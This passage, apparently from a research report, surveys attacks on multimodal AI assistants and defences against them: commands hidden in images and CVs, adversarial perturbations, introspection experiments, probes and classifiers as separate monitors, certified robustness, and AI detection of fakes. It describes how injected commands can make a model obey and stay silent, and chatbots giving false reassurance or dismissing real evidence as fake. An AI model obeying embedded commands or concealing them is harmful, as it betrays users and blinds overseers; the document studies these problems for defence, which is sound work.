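The figures from September 2026 are less clear. Reasoning reduced the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 3.61% to 2.68%, but Sonnet 5 had about 24 successful attempts against it with reasoning and 12 without, in some 8,000 attempts each. With so few successes, the Sonnet difference may mean little. Earlier comparisons of this kind are also unreliable. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed.

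Whether reasoning can help should depend on the information available to it. A model can read the command in the CV's margin and work out that a recruiter is unlikely to have written it. When a perturbation has made the encoder represent a tank as an ambulance, further reasoning starts from that error. The audio-language model that Seth and colleagues told to think step by step accepted more false premises about absent sounds. Reasoning might still catch a perturbed picture if its apparent content conflicts with other evidence, for example if the model sees an ambulance but the caption describes an armoured division.

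### Can a model report a change in its own state?

If an altered picture changes a model's internal numbers in an unusual way, the model might be able to learn to report that something is off, even without knowing anything about the picture. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) reports the best-known test of whether models have any such ability. Lindsey recorded a model's internal numbers for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might add such patterns to its internal numbers, added one during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

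Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable strength. It seldom reported a concept when none had been added. If the pattern was too weak, the model missed it, and if it was too strong, the replies became confused. In some trials the model named the concept before writing anything related to it, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words.

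Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect and name such additions. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on examples. Before training, the model detected and named 0.4% of the additions. Afterwards it got 85% right on concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in the control trials.

These experiments show that a model's words can depend on its internal state as well as on the text it is given, but they don't show that a model would notice an altered picture. The experimenter's pattern comes from outside and fits nothing in the conversation, which gives the model a mismatch to detect. A successful perturbation makes the encoder's output resemble what a genuine photograph of an ambulance would have produced. The later layers may have no such mismatch to detect, because that output is their only source of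 information about what the picture shows.

Another of Lindsey's experiments supports this. He inserted an unrelated word as the model's own reply, such as "bread" in answer to a question about a painting, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Making the earlier activations consistent with the word thus removed the evidence the model had used to recognise the intrusion. An attacker who changes the encoder's output alters the record in the same way, from the start of processing.

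Embedded instructions are a more promising case for self-report. A command in a picture leaves the user's request intact, so the model has two competing instructions, and the probes in ARGUS could detect which one it was following. A model could in principle learn to report this itself. A test would compare its reports with the probe's output on kinds of commands it wasn't trained on, and count how often it reported a command that wasn't there.

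### When the model that reports reads the same input

The main objection is that the assistant bases its suspicion on the same input that may have corrupted its reading. If that reading is wrong, its judgment of the reading may be wrong too.

The objection is strongest for perturbations and much weaker for embedded instructions, which the model generally reads correctly. Howard's assistants could describe the sixth problem accurately because nothing had interfered with their reading of it. The danger with embedded instructions is that the model will obey them. The hidden text could have included an order not to mention it, and a model that follows one embedded command may well follow another. The model is therefore least likely to report the attacks it fails to resist, which are the ones that most need reporting.

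Developers can respond by adding a checker that is separate from the assistant. In the coding test above, Anthropic's probes stopped 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. The number of breached scenarios fell by less, from 31 to 18, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to get past both the model and the probes. Improved safeguards also helped in Anthropic's earlier browser-use tests, where an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% to 1.4% of attempts.

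A second check adds less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are unrelated and 10% when they miss the same attacks. Anthropic's probes examine the model's input, and in its coding product another classifier examines the model's next action, so a command the probes miss may still be stopped when it leads to a dangerous action. That classifier can judge the action without determining what the picture really showed. Independence is harder to achieve for perturbed images. The detector built by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, sits outside the model but uses the same encoder's output.

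Comparing two views of the same input avoids the objection in some cases. Howard's hidden problem is in the extracted text but not on the rendered page, so a program that converted the page to an image, read the text in the image and compared it with the extracted text would find the problem. It would not need to determine whether the extra text is malicious. This method would not help with the CV, because its pale text is part of the image, though increasing the contrast might make that text as visible to the recruiter as it is to the model.

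ERASE suggests that a developer could also blank out part of a recording while the assistant is running and compare how much the answer changes. A large change would be suspicious if the blanked part had nothing to do with the question. But the answer should depend heavily on some parts of the recording, so the developer would need a way to identify them, preferably without relying on the same model.

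Tools can bring in evidence that the attacker did not prepare. An assistant that doubts a seller's photograph of a phone could zoom in on the screen, search the web for the same picture, or ask the seller for another angle. The enlarged image still passes through the same encoder, although the change of scale may disrupt a perturbation. A web page may contain commands, which is why Anthropic uses probes to check tool results before the model acts on them. The seller could also doctor the second photograph, but would then have to make the two altered pictures consistent.

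## What resistance to manipulation can be proved?

A detector that withstands every attack its developers try may still fail against the next one, as the best detector of 2017 did when Carlini and Wagner attacked it a second time. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters a model's output, so within that limit it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. So far, the limits are narrow, and the best-developed certificates are for systems that choose from a list of labels.

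### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a guarantee from almost any image classifier. The system makes many copies of a photograph and adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label, or abstains if the vote is too close.

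A small change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original one, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic the classifier is on any single copy. The winning label is certain to stay the same for every change smaller than

R = (s/2) × (Q(pA) − Q(pB))

Here s is the noise level, the typical size of the random change to each value. At least a share pA of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and no other label gets more than a share pB. Q is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Q(0.9) is about 1.28, the point on the bell curve with 90% of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

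With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.0017, which is less than half of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could also concentrate the change, moving a hundred values by 16 levels each or a single value by 163.

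The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. With two labels, a change of size d can reduce the winner's share from pA to no less than N(Q(pA) − d/s), where N is the normal distribution function. In the example, a change of 0.3 can reduce a 90% share to 75%, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, so the winner no longer has a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible from the vote shares alone.

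The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property and notes that it lets developers apply smoothing to any classifier without modifying it. The guarantee is of little use, though, if the classifier can't recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and his co-authors trained theirs on pictures with noise added. These are their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

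| Largest change covered | Noise level | Right answers | Right answers guaranteed against such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Adding more noise makes it possible to guarantee resistance to larger perturbations, but it also hides more of the image. Assistants' tasks often depend on fine detail, and noise strong enough to mask a perturbation may also make the second digit of a dose unreadable.

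The guarantee is also slow to compute, because a system has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on a single graphics card, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Smaller samples support only smaller guarantees. With the same 0.1% chance of error, a unanimous vote of 100 copies shows only that pA is at least 0.933, which limits R to 1.5 times the noise level. A unanimous vote of 100,000 raises the limit to only 3.8 times the noise level. Returning an answer without a radius is much faster, taking 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

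### What an abstention means

An abstention shows only that the vote was close, not that the system detected an attack. With 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%, so most of the earlier abstentions came from counting too few votes. An attacker can also force an abstention by altering a picture so that the vote splits almost evenly. If the attacker changes a picture by more than R, the vote may be unanimous for a wrong label.

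The radius is more useful for judging the effect of tampering. Suppose a system certifies its answer for the photograph it received, up to a radius of 0.64. If someone had altered that photograph by less than 0.64, the original would lie within the radius and have got the same answer. An assistant could therefore truthfully tell its user that no alteration smaller than this affected the answer. The certificate doesn't show whether anyone altered the photograph, or whether the answer is right, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer for a picture and everything near it.

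### Stickers and patches

An attacker with a sticker completely changes a small area of the image, and that change is usually far larger than a radius like 0.64 covers. Certificates for patches therefore assume a limit on the area of the change and cover any change within that area.

Most of these defences work by covering parts of the picture. Suppose a classifier labels photographs of phones "scratched" or "new", and the seller of a scratched phone adds a printed patch somewhere in the photograph to get the label "new". The system makes copies of the photograph, each with a different square blanked out, and chooses the squares so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. The copy with the patch covered is identical to the one the system would have made from the unpatched photograph, because the only part that differed is now blank. If every blanked copy of the unpatched photograph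 would be labelled "scratched", at least one copy of the patched photograph must be too. The full patched photograph is labelled "new", so the system detects the disagreement and issues a warning.

This argument fails if some blanked copies of the honest photograph get the wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends it to many of these cases with a method called HiCert. HiCert warns if any copy gets a different label from the whole picture, or gets its label with confidence below a threshold. An honest photograph is then protected as long as every wrongly labelled copy has confidence below that threshold. If an attacker's patch gives the whole picture a false label, the copy that hides the patch either gets a different label or gets the same one with too little confidence, and HiCert warns in both cases.

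They tested both rules on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the picture, with a classifier that was right 82.5% of the time:

| Rule for warning | Pictures labelled correctly and protected | Correctly labelled clean pictures flagged | Wrongly labelled clean pictures not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
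| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert protects nearly every picture that the classifier labels correctly, but it also flags almost half of those pictures when nobody has tampered with them. Zhou and colleagues argue this is acceptable where safety matters more than convenience, such as at a checkpoint that can send flagged items for inspection. The warnings also catch many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so answers without a warning are 97.5% accurate, compared with 91.3% under the simpler rule.

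In one comparison, an attack program generated patches for ImageNet pictures. HiCert caught every successful patch for 94% of the pictures, while the simpler rule did so for 67.2%.

Developers can check whether a picture is protected only if they know its true label, so these percentages describe test collections. Someone who submits a new photograph learns only whether it triggered a warning. *MRCert* (2026) describes its masking method as the first that can guarantee the right label for a picture that contains a patch when the system receives it.

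Recovering the right label is harder than giving a warning. *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.5% robust accuracy against patches covering 2% of the picture. The best earlier method of its kind had 64.9% robust accuracy. With a different type of network, CertMask's robust accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.3% as the masks grew from 56 to 120 pixels wide, because larger masks hide more of the object.

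### Answer sets that allow for tampering

Developers can also make conformal prediction withstand small alterations to an input. The medicine-label system from earlier returned every dose with a probability of at least 0.15, a threshold chosen so that its sets contained the right dose 90% of the time. An attacker could break this guarantee by lowering the right dose's probability to 0.10.

Smoothing limits how much an attacker can lower a dose's score. Suppose the system scores each dose by its average probability over many noisy copies of the photograph and sets the 0.15 cut-off using those averages. With a noise level of 0.5, an attacker limited to a total change of 0.25 can't reduce a score of 0.15 below N(Q(0.15) − 0.5), which is about 0.062. If the system lowers its cut-off to 0.062, every dose in the original photograph's set also appears in the altered photograph's set, so the 90%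 guarantee still holds.

The drawback is longer lists, so the smeared label might now produce four possible doses instead of three. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) therefore measures the average size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right answer, since a system could always be right by listing every possible dose.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation to one noisy copy per picture but gives a weaker guarantee. Earlier methods guaranteed that if the original picture's set contained the right answer, the altered picture's set would too. This one guarantees only that sets for altered pictures contain the right answer often enough on average over the random noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee.

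All these methods lower the cut-off by the same amount for every picture, whether it is a user's own photograph or one from an anonymous seller, so the longer list is not evidence that anyone tampered with the picture.

### Models that reply in sentences

Smoothing relies on counting votes, but an assistant may describe the same photograph in many different ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to sort the replies. This model can classify each reply as harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or group replies that mean the same thing. The group with the most replies wins, and the usual formula gives a radius.

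The judge will make mistakes, so the proof includes a correction. If the judge puts a share q of the replies in the winning group and is wrong with probability e, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, if q is 0.80 and e is 0.05, p is about 0.83. When q is above one half, p is never smaller than q, so q is a safe lower bound even if the judge's exact error rate is unknown. But this assumes there are only two groups and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. A judge that sometimes mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones, but never the reverse, would make the harmless share look too large.

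Seferis and his co-authors tested only the version that sorts replies into harmful and harmless. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, harmful requests with a picture, since altering the picture can make such a model comply. With a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the average radius was similar to those of image classifiers. At least one request could not be certified because the model's replies to the noisy copies were mostly harmful.

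Using 100 copies instead of 1,000 reduced the average radius by about 40%, and the share of requests certified at a given radius by about 10%. It also cut the time from 38 seconds to 2.8 seconds on four data-centre chips, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply. This might be practical for an occasional important decision, but doing it for every photograph a user uploads would still take a lot of computation.

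The certificate guarantees only that the judge's verdict stays the same. If an altered photograph makes a shopping assistant describe a scratched phone as new, the judge still labels the false reply "harmless", so the certificate remains valid. Grouping replies by meaning would give the buyer a more useful guarantee, but it requires a judge that reliably detects when two descriptions agree.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify an earlier stage, the list of numbers that the vision encoder produces. Their system averages these lists over many noisy copies of a picture. The guarantee concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After an attack of size d, the similarity to the original list is at least

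2N(Q(S) − d/s) − 1

where S is (1 + c)/2 and c is the average similarity between the original list and those for the noisy copies. If c is 0.9, the noise level is 0.5 and the attacker's change is 0.25, the similarity stays above about 0.75.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly on noisy images, so the researchers added two small networks, one to remove noise from the image and one to correct the encoder's output. For CLIP, a widely used encoder, this raised the average radius within which similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. For SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, the radius rose to 0.514.

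How much this reduces accuracy depends heavily on the task. With CLIP and a classifier for 50 kinds of object, 95.9% of answers on clean pictures were right, and 72.6% were both right and guaranteed against changes of up to 0.5. When the task was to find the matching caption among many, accuracy was 56.1% on clean pictures, but only 3.6% of answers were both right and guaranteed against the same changes. Many captions were close in meaning, so a small shift in the encoder's output could change which one matched best. An assistant that writes free text also has to choose between many similar statements.

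The researchers did not certify the text that an assistant writes, but they tested it under attack. LLaVA 1.5 described 92% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 1% under the strongest attack, and smoothing the encoder raised accuracy under that attack to 65%. With eight noisy copies, a description took 0.89 seconds. The attacks changed each value by up to 16 levels out of 255. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows a total change of about 24, almost fifty times the best average certified radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the improvement, which was shown experimentally against three existing attacks. Xia and colleagues list guarantees for open-ended replies as future work, and Jain and colleagues conclude that certifying a whole assistant, including how it generates text and follows instructions, remains challenging.

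### What smoothing certifies in a recording

Developers can add noise to the sound wave itself or to the spectrogram computed from it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that the guarantees differ, because smoothing certifies only the numbers that receive the noise. A radius certified for the spectrogram doesn't directly establish how much change to the sound wave the system can withstand. A change of a given size may also be negligible in a loud recording but obvious in a quiet one, so the paper recommends reporting the radius relative to the signal and stating how the system adjusts the volume.

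A three-second voice command has 48,000 measurements. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius is only 3.8 times the noise level, while the smoothing noise has a total size of 219 times that level. To be covered, a change spread evenly over the command must therefore be roughly 35 decibels quieter than the smoothing noise. If a recogniser worked perfectly with noise as loud as the speech, the guarantee would cover changes about 35 decibels quieter than the speech, but when Pizarro and colleagues optimised attacks against their precision-based detector, the added noise was only 17 to 19 decibels quieter.

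*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applies smoothing to assistants that listen and speak at the same time. It adds noise to a compressed representation of the sound, with more noise in some directions than in others. This certified up to 10 percentage points more cases than adding equal noise in every direction.

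The researchers had to use separate versions of the method for training and certification. The training version chooses new noise for each moment of sound, depending on what the sound contains. The certified version keeps the noise distribution fixed, because the proof compares the same distribution centred on two nearby recordings. If the noise depended on the recording, an attacker who altered the recording would also alter the distribution. The paper reports its guarantees separately from the results of attack experiments, where the model withstood much larger changes than the certificate covers.

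### Hardening a model without proof

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but offers no guarantee. At each step, a program alters the training pictures to make the model's answers as wrong as possible, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested how well this works for LLaVA with different vision encoders. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The caption scores in the table measure agreement with captions written by people, and higher is better:

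| Vision encoder | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Questions answered correctly, clean | Questions answered correctly, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP hardened afterwards) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Hardened during large-scale training on pictures with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of the assistant | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

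The encoder in the third row was hardened from the start on a huge collection of web pictures. FARE had to stay close to the original CLIP so that developers could swap it into existing assistants, and Malik and colleagues blame this restriction for its weaker results. Adversarial training of an assistant that still had the ordinary CLIP encoder lowered its caption score on clean pictures to 54.8 and left its score under attack at zero.

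FARE's results also show the value of a proof. Its caption score was 39.0 under a simpler attack and 13.0 under the stronger one, with the same limit on changes, and an even better attack might reduce it further. A better attack can't lower a certified accuracy. But adversarial training held up fairly well against changes far larger than any certificate for these models covers, and it doesn't require thousands of noisy copies of each picture.

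Malik and his co-authors also tried adding noise to pictures without certification. This greatly improved the ordinary model's results, even against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over it, but it did not protect against fully adaptive attackers. Warning the ordinary model that a picture might have been altered, or certainly had been, barely helped. The same warnings helped the hardened models more, presumably because their encoders still passed on useful information about the picture.

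Hardening reduces how often an assistant needs to doubt a picture, but it does not identify which pictures to doubt. When the hardened model answers a question incorrectly under attack, the method produces no warning.

### Why commands and staged scenes fall outside the guarantees

Readable text usually changes a picture far more than these certificates allow. Suppose the command in the margin of the CV covers 5,000 pixels and is only 20 grey levels darker than the paper. The total change is then about 9.6, fifteen times the certified radius of 0.64.

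Certificates for patches apply to any content inside the patch, so they could cover a short command in one corner of a photograph if the system only had to choose a label. They are a poor fit for an assistant reading a CV because the blank squares would hide the applicant's qualifications as well as the command, and the assistant's summaries should differ depending on which qualifications it could read.

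A larger radius would not solve this problem. A certificate guarantees that the output stays the same, but an assistant that reads documents must respond to small pieces of text. If a few words in the margin could never change its answer, it would resist a malicious command written there, but it would also miss a handwritten note correcting the dose on a prescription. The command and the correction may be equally small and legible. They differ in who wrote them and whether the user wants the assistant to act on them, and no measure of distance between images captures those differences.

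Some certificates cover changes in what a picture shows. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text descriptions to represent changes in properties such as shape, size or style, and calculates how far such a change can go before the model chooses a different label. This method could show that a model still recognises a chair when the style of the picture changes, but it does not address whether the model should obey a sentence written on the chair.

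An attacker can fabricate an input without altering an honest original. A certificate could prove that slight changes to the cloned voice message would not change its transcript, but this would be just as true of a genuine message from the daughter.

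## Can an assistant tell a genuine picture or recording from a fabricated one?

If a father receives a message in a cloned version of his daughter's voice, an assistant could transcribe it perfectly and he would still not know whether she had spoken. Better perception helps only if the forgery contains a detectable flaw. A good enough generator leaves none, and a genuine video with a false caption, such as footage of a fire in Glasgow labelled "Tel Aviv", has none to find either.

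The best models now beat most people at spotting AI-generated faces, at least on one set of portraits. Results for video and sound are much worse, though the tests are older or used weaker models. Assistants also call genuine material fake, but researchers have measured that error less often.

### Faces

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in June and July 2026 on 66 real photographs and 132 AI-generated versions of the same people, made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each model received four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time as real or AI, giving its confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged 20 portraits from the same collection.

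| Judge | Real photographs called real | AI portraits called AI | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| Adults aged 20–69 | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% |

Opus 4.8 caught nearly every fake, so it would have ranked near the top on a test that used only fakes. But it also labeled about two-thirds of the real photographs as AI-generated.

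A model's errors depend on how well it can separate the two kinds of portrait and on how much suspicion it needs before it answers "AI". Kim and colleagues measure the first with

d′ = Q(H) − Q(F)

where H is the share of AI portraits the model called AI, F is the share of real photographs it called AI, and Q is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the formula for certificates. A small correction keeps shares of 0% and 100% from giving infinite values. For Sol, d′ is 1.12 − (−2.01), or 3.13. For Fable 5 it is 3.41, and for adults in their twenties 2.33. So Fable 5 separated real from generated faces at least as well as Sol did, but answered "AI" on much weaker suspicion.

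The two models' verdicts therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Fable 5 was about 4.4 times as likely to label a generated portrait "AI" as it was a real one. For Sol the ratio was nearly 60, though this rests on a single real photograph that it labeled "AI". Fable 5, however, never labeled a generated portrait real, while Sol did so 17 times.

By July, the models' stated confidence was of some help. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and its confidence was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For most of the June models, confidence on right and wrong answers differed by no more than two points. But the models expressed essentially no doubt in the reasons they gave, whereas 49% of the people said they had relied on a feeling.

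The reasons models give for their verdicts are also poor evidence. When models said the skin in a picture was too smooth, their accuracy was 78 points below average on real photographs and 24 points above average on AI portraits. Models that answered "AI" usually also wrote that the skin was too smooth, whatever it looked like, so the explanation adds little to the verdict, even if a user finds it convincing.

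The verdicts were not very stable either. Kim and colleagues ran each model six times with different labelled examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Some of that was random variation between runs. The test covered only faces, and the generators were a year old. The photographs and the generated versions were already public online, so some models may have trained on them.

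### Videos and news pictures

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a January test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots about each video, "Is this real?" and "Is this AI-generated?"

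| Chatbot | Missed, logo removed | Missed, logo visible | Disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% | 0% | 10% |

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT seldom told users this, and it said one of the fakes "does not appear to be AI-generated". Grok attributed a video with a visible logo to "Sora News", which does not exist.

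NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a miss, so the first two columns somewhat overstate how often the chatbots gave false reassurance. NewsGuard also used no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. Kim's results suggest that the chatbots' newer models may do better, but those results are for faces in still portraits, which are an easier case than staged news footage.

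From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims that were already circulating. They asked each model a neutral question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check on it, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models called a generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window real. In several cases, models assigned genuine footage to the wrong event. For example, Grok and ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate.

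The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had often supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures, so some of these errors may be poor evidence of how well the models read images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them, though Full Fact had published many of its articles by then. In Full Fact's own second round, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself because someone else had investigated the picture, and the models often cited the fact check.

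Assistants still disagreed in September 2026 about a picture that appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on a finger at a White House dinner. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said there was too little evidence to tell, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

### Voices

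Audio-language models without special training are bad at telling genuine recordings from fabricated ones. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) tested five open models on speech rebuilt by neural codecs, programs that compress a voice into a short code and generate sound from it. The models were right about fewer than 20% of recordings in each of two collections, while random guessing would be right about half the time. This is most likely because they accepted most of the fakes as genuine.

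*Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested two open models on an older collection of fake speech. They performed close to chance, but training on labelled examples helped a great deal. The trained Qwen2-Audio reached 95% accuracy with one prompt. With another it reached 90%, but its score averaged over the two kinds of recording was 0.48 out of 1. If nine in ten recordings were of one kind, a model would get about 90% and 0.48 by giving the same answer every time.

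These are small open models, so the results don't show how a leading commercial assistant would judge the daughter's message, but they also give the father no reason to rely on one.

### Genuine material called fake

In Full Fact's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The footage was real, though people were sharing it with a false caption. The model gave the same wrong answer after Full Fact had published its article, so the correction that worked for the Ryanair picture did not work here.

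Programs built only to detect AI images also mistake real photographs for generated ones, at rates that depend strongly on their training. *SSAFE* (2026) compares four collections of training pictures by testing a detector on recent photographs from smartphones and photo websites. The detector correctly passed 29.7% of the real photographs after training on one collection of 50,000 pictures, and 98.3% after training on a carefully selected 10,000. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, which sells such a detector, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make real images look generated. He added that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

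People also dismiss genuine images as fake, sometimes on purpose. After strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts labelled it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes this as one of many cases in which the existence of convincing fakes made real evidence easier to dismiss. Researchers named this effect the "liar's dividend" in 2018. In another case, strangers accused Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled, but the blanket was real and the text was just misspelled. In Kim's data, people who said they looked for abnormal text were slightly less accurate than those who didn't.

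An assistant that wrongly confirms such an accusation makes it seem technically authoritative, while one that accepts every picture helps forgers. During the same war, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro told Full Fact that a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was real.

### Why outdated knowledge makes the news look false

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected this, and when he showed it news articles and images from that year, it called them fabricated. It "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year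 2025*. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

Reasoning of this kind can be valid at every step and still end in the wrong place. The odds that a pictured event happened, after someone produces a photograph of it, are

new odds = old odds × P(photograph | event happened) / P(photograph | event did not happen)

Suppose a photograph shows soldiers leading away a captured president. An assistant whose training data end before the capture might give the event odds of 1 to 1,000. If such a photograph is 20 times as likely to turn up if the capture happened than if it didn't, seeing it raises the odds to 1 to 50, and the assistant is still 98% confident that the picture is fake. If it had started from even odds, the same photograph would have left it 95% confident that the capture was real.

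More photographs from the same user add almost nothing, because an assistant that suspects the user of faking one will suspect the user of faking all of them. If the photographs were independent, a second would raise the probability of the capture from 2% to about 29%, and a third would raise it to 89%. This fits Karpathy's account, in which his articles and images changed nothing but a search did, since the search results didn't come from him.

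The mistake is in the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 may have been sensible when the training data ended, but a lot can happen in a year, and the assistant has to allow for events it could not have learned of. If it doesn't, it is especially likely to misjudge the most newsworthy pictures, because they show what nobody expected.

Hours after the United States seized Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT answered a question about it with "That didn't happen", and the search service Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. These were typed questions without pictures, but an assistant that starts from that belief would have reason to call footage of the raid fake. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the errors to the automated systems that decide whether a question needs a search, and not simply to outdated models. Two days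 after the attack, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly by searching the web, and its developer is unlikely to have retrained it in the meantime. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have given it less computation as a result, so the mistaken flag seems to have led Perplexity to doubt a real event.

Gemini 3 made this mistake even without an argument about the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because it was set in 2025.

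### What watermarks and signed records establish

Since appearance is unreliable, developers have begun attaching to files evidence of where they came from. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two methods the company uses together.

Under C2PA, an industry standard, the software that makes or edits a picture records details such as the tool and the time, and signs them with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and altering the signed content makes it invalid. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record, but it can't show that the scene was genuine, because a camera can also sign a photograph of actors or of a screen. Taking a screenshot, changing the file format or uploading the picture to a website can remove the record.

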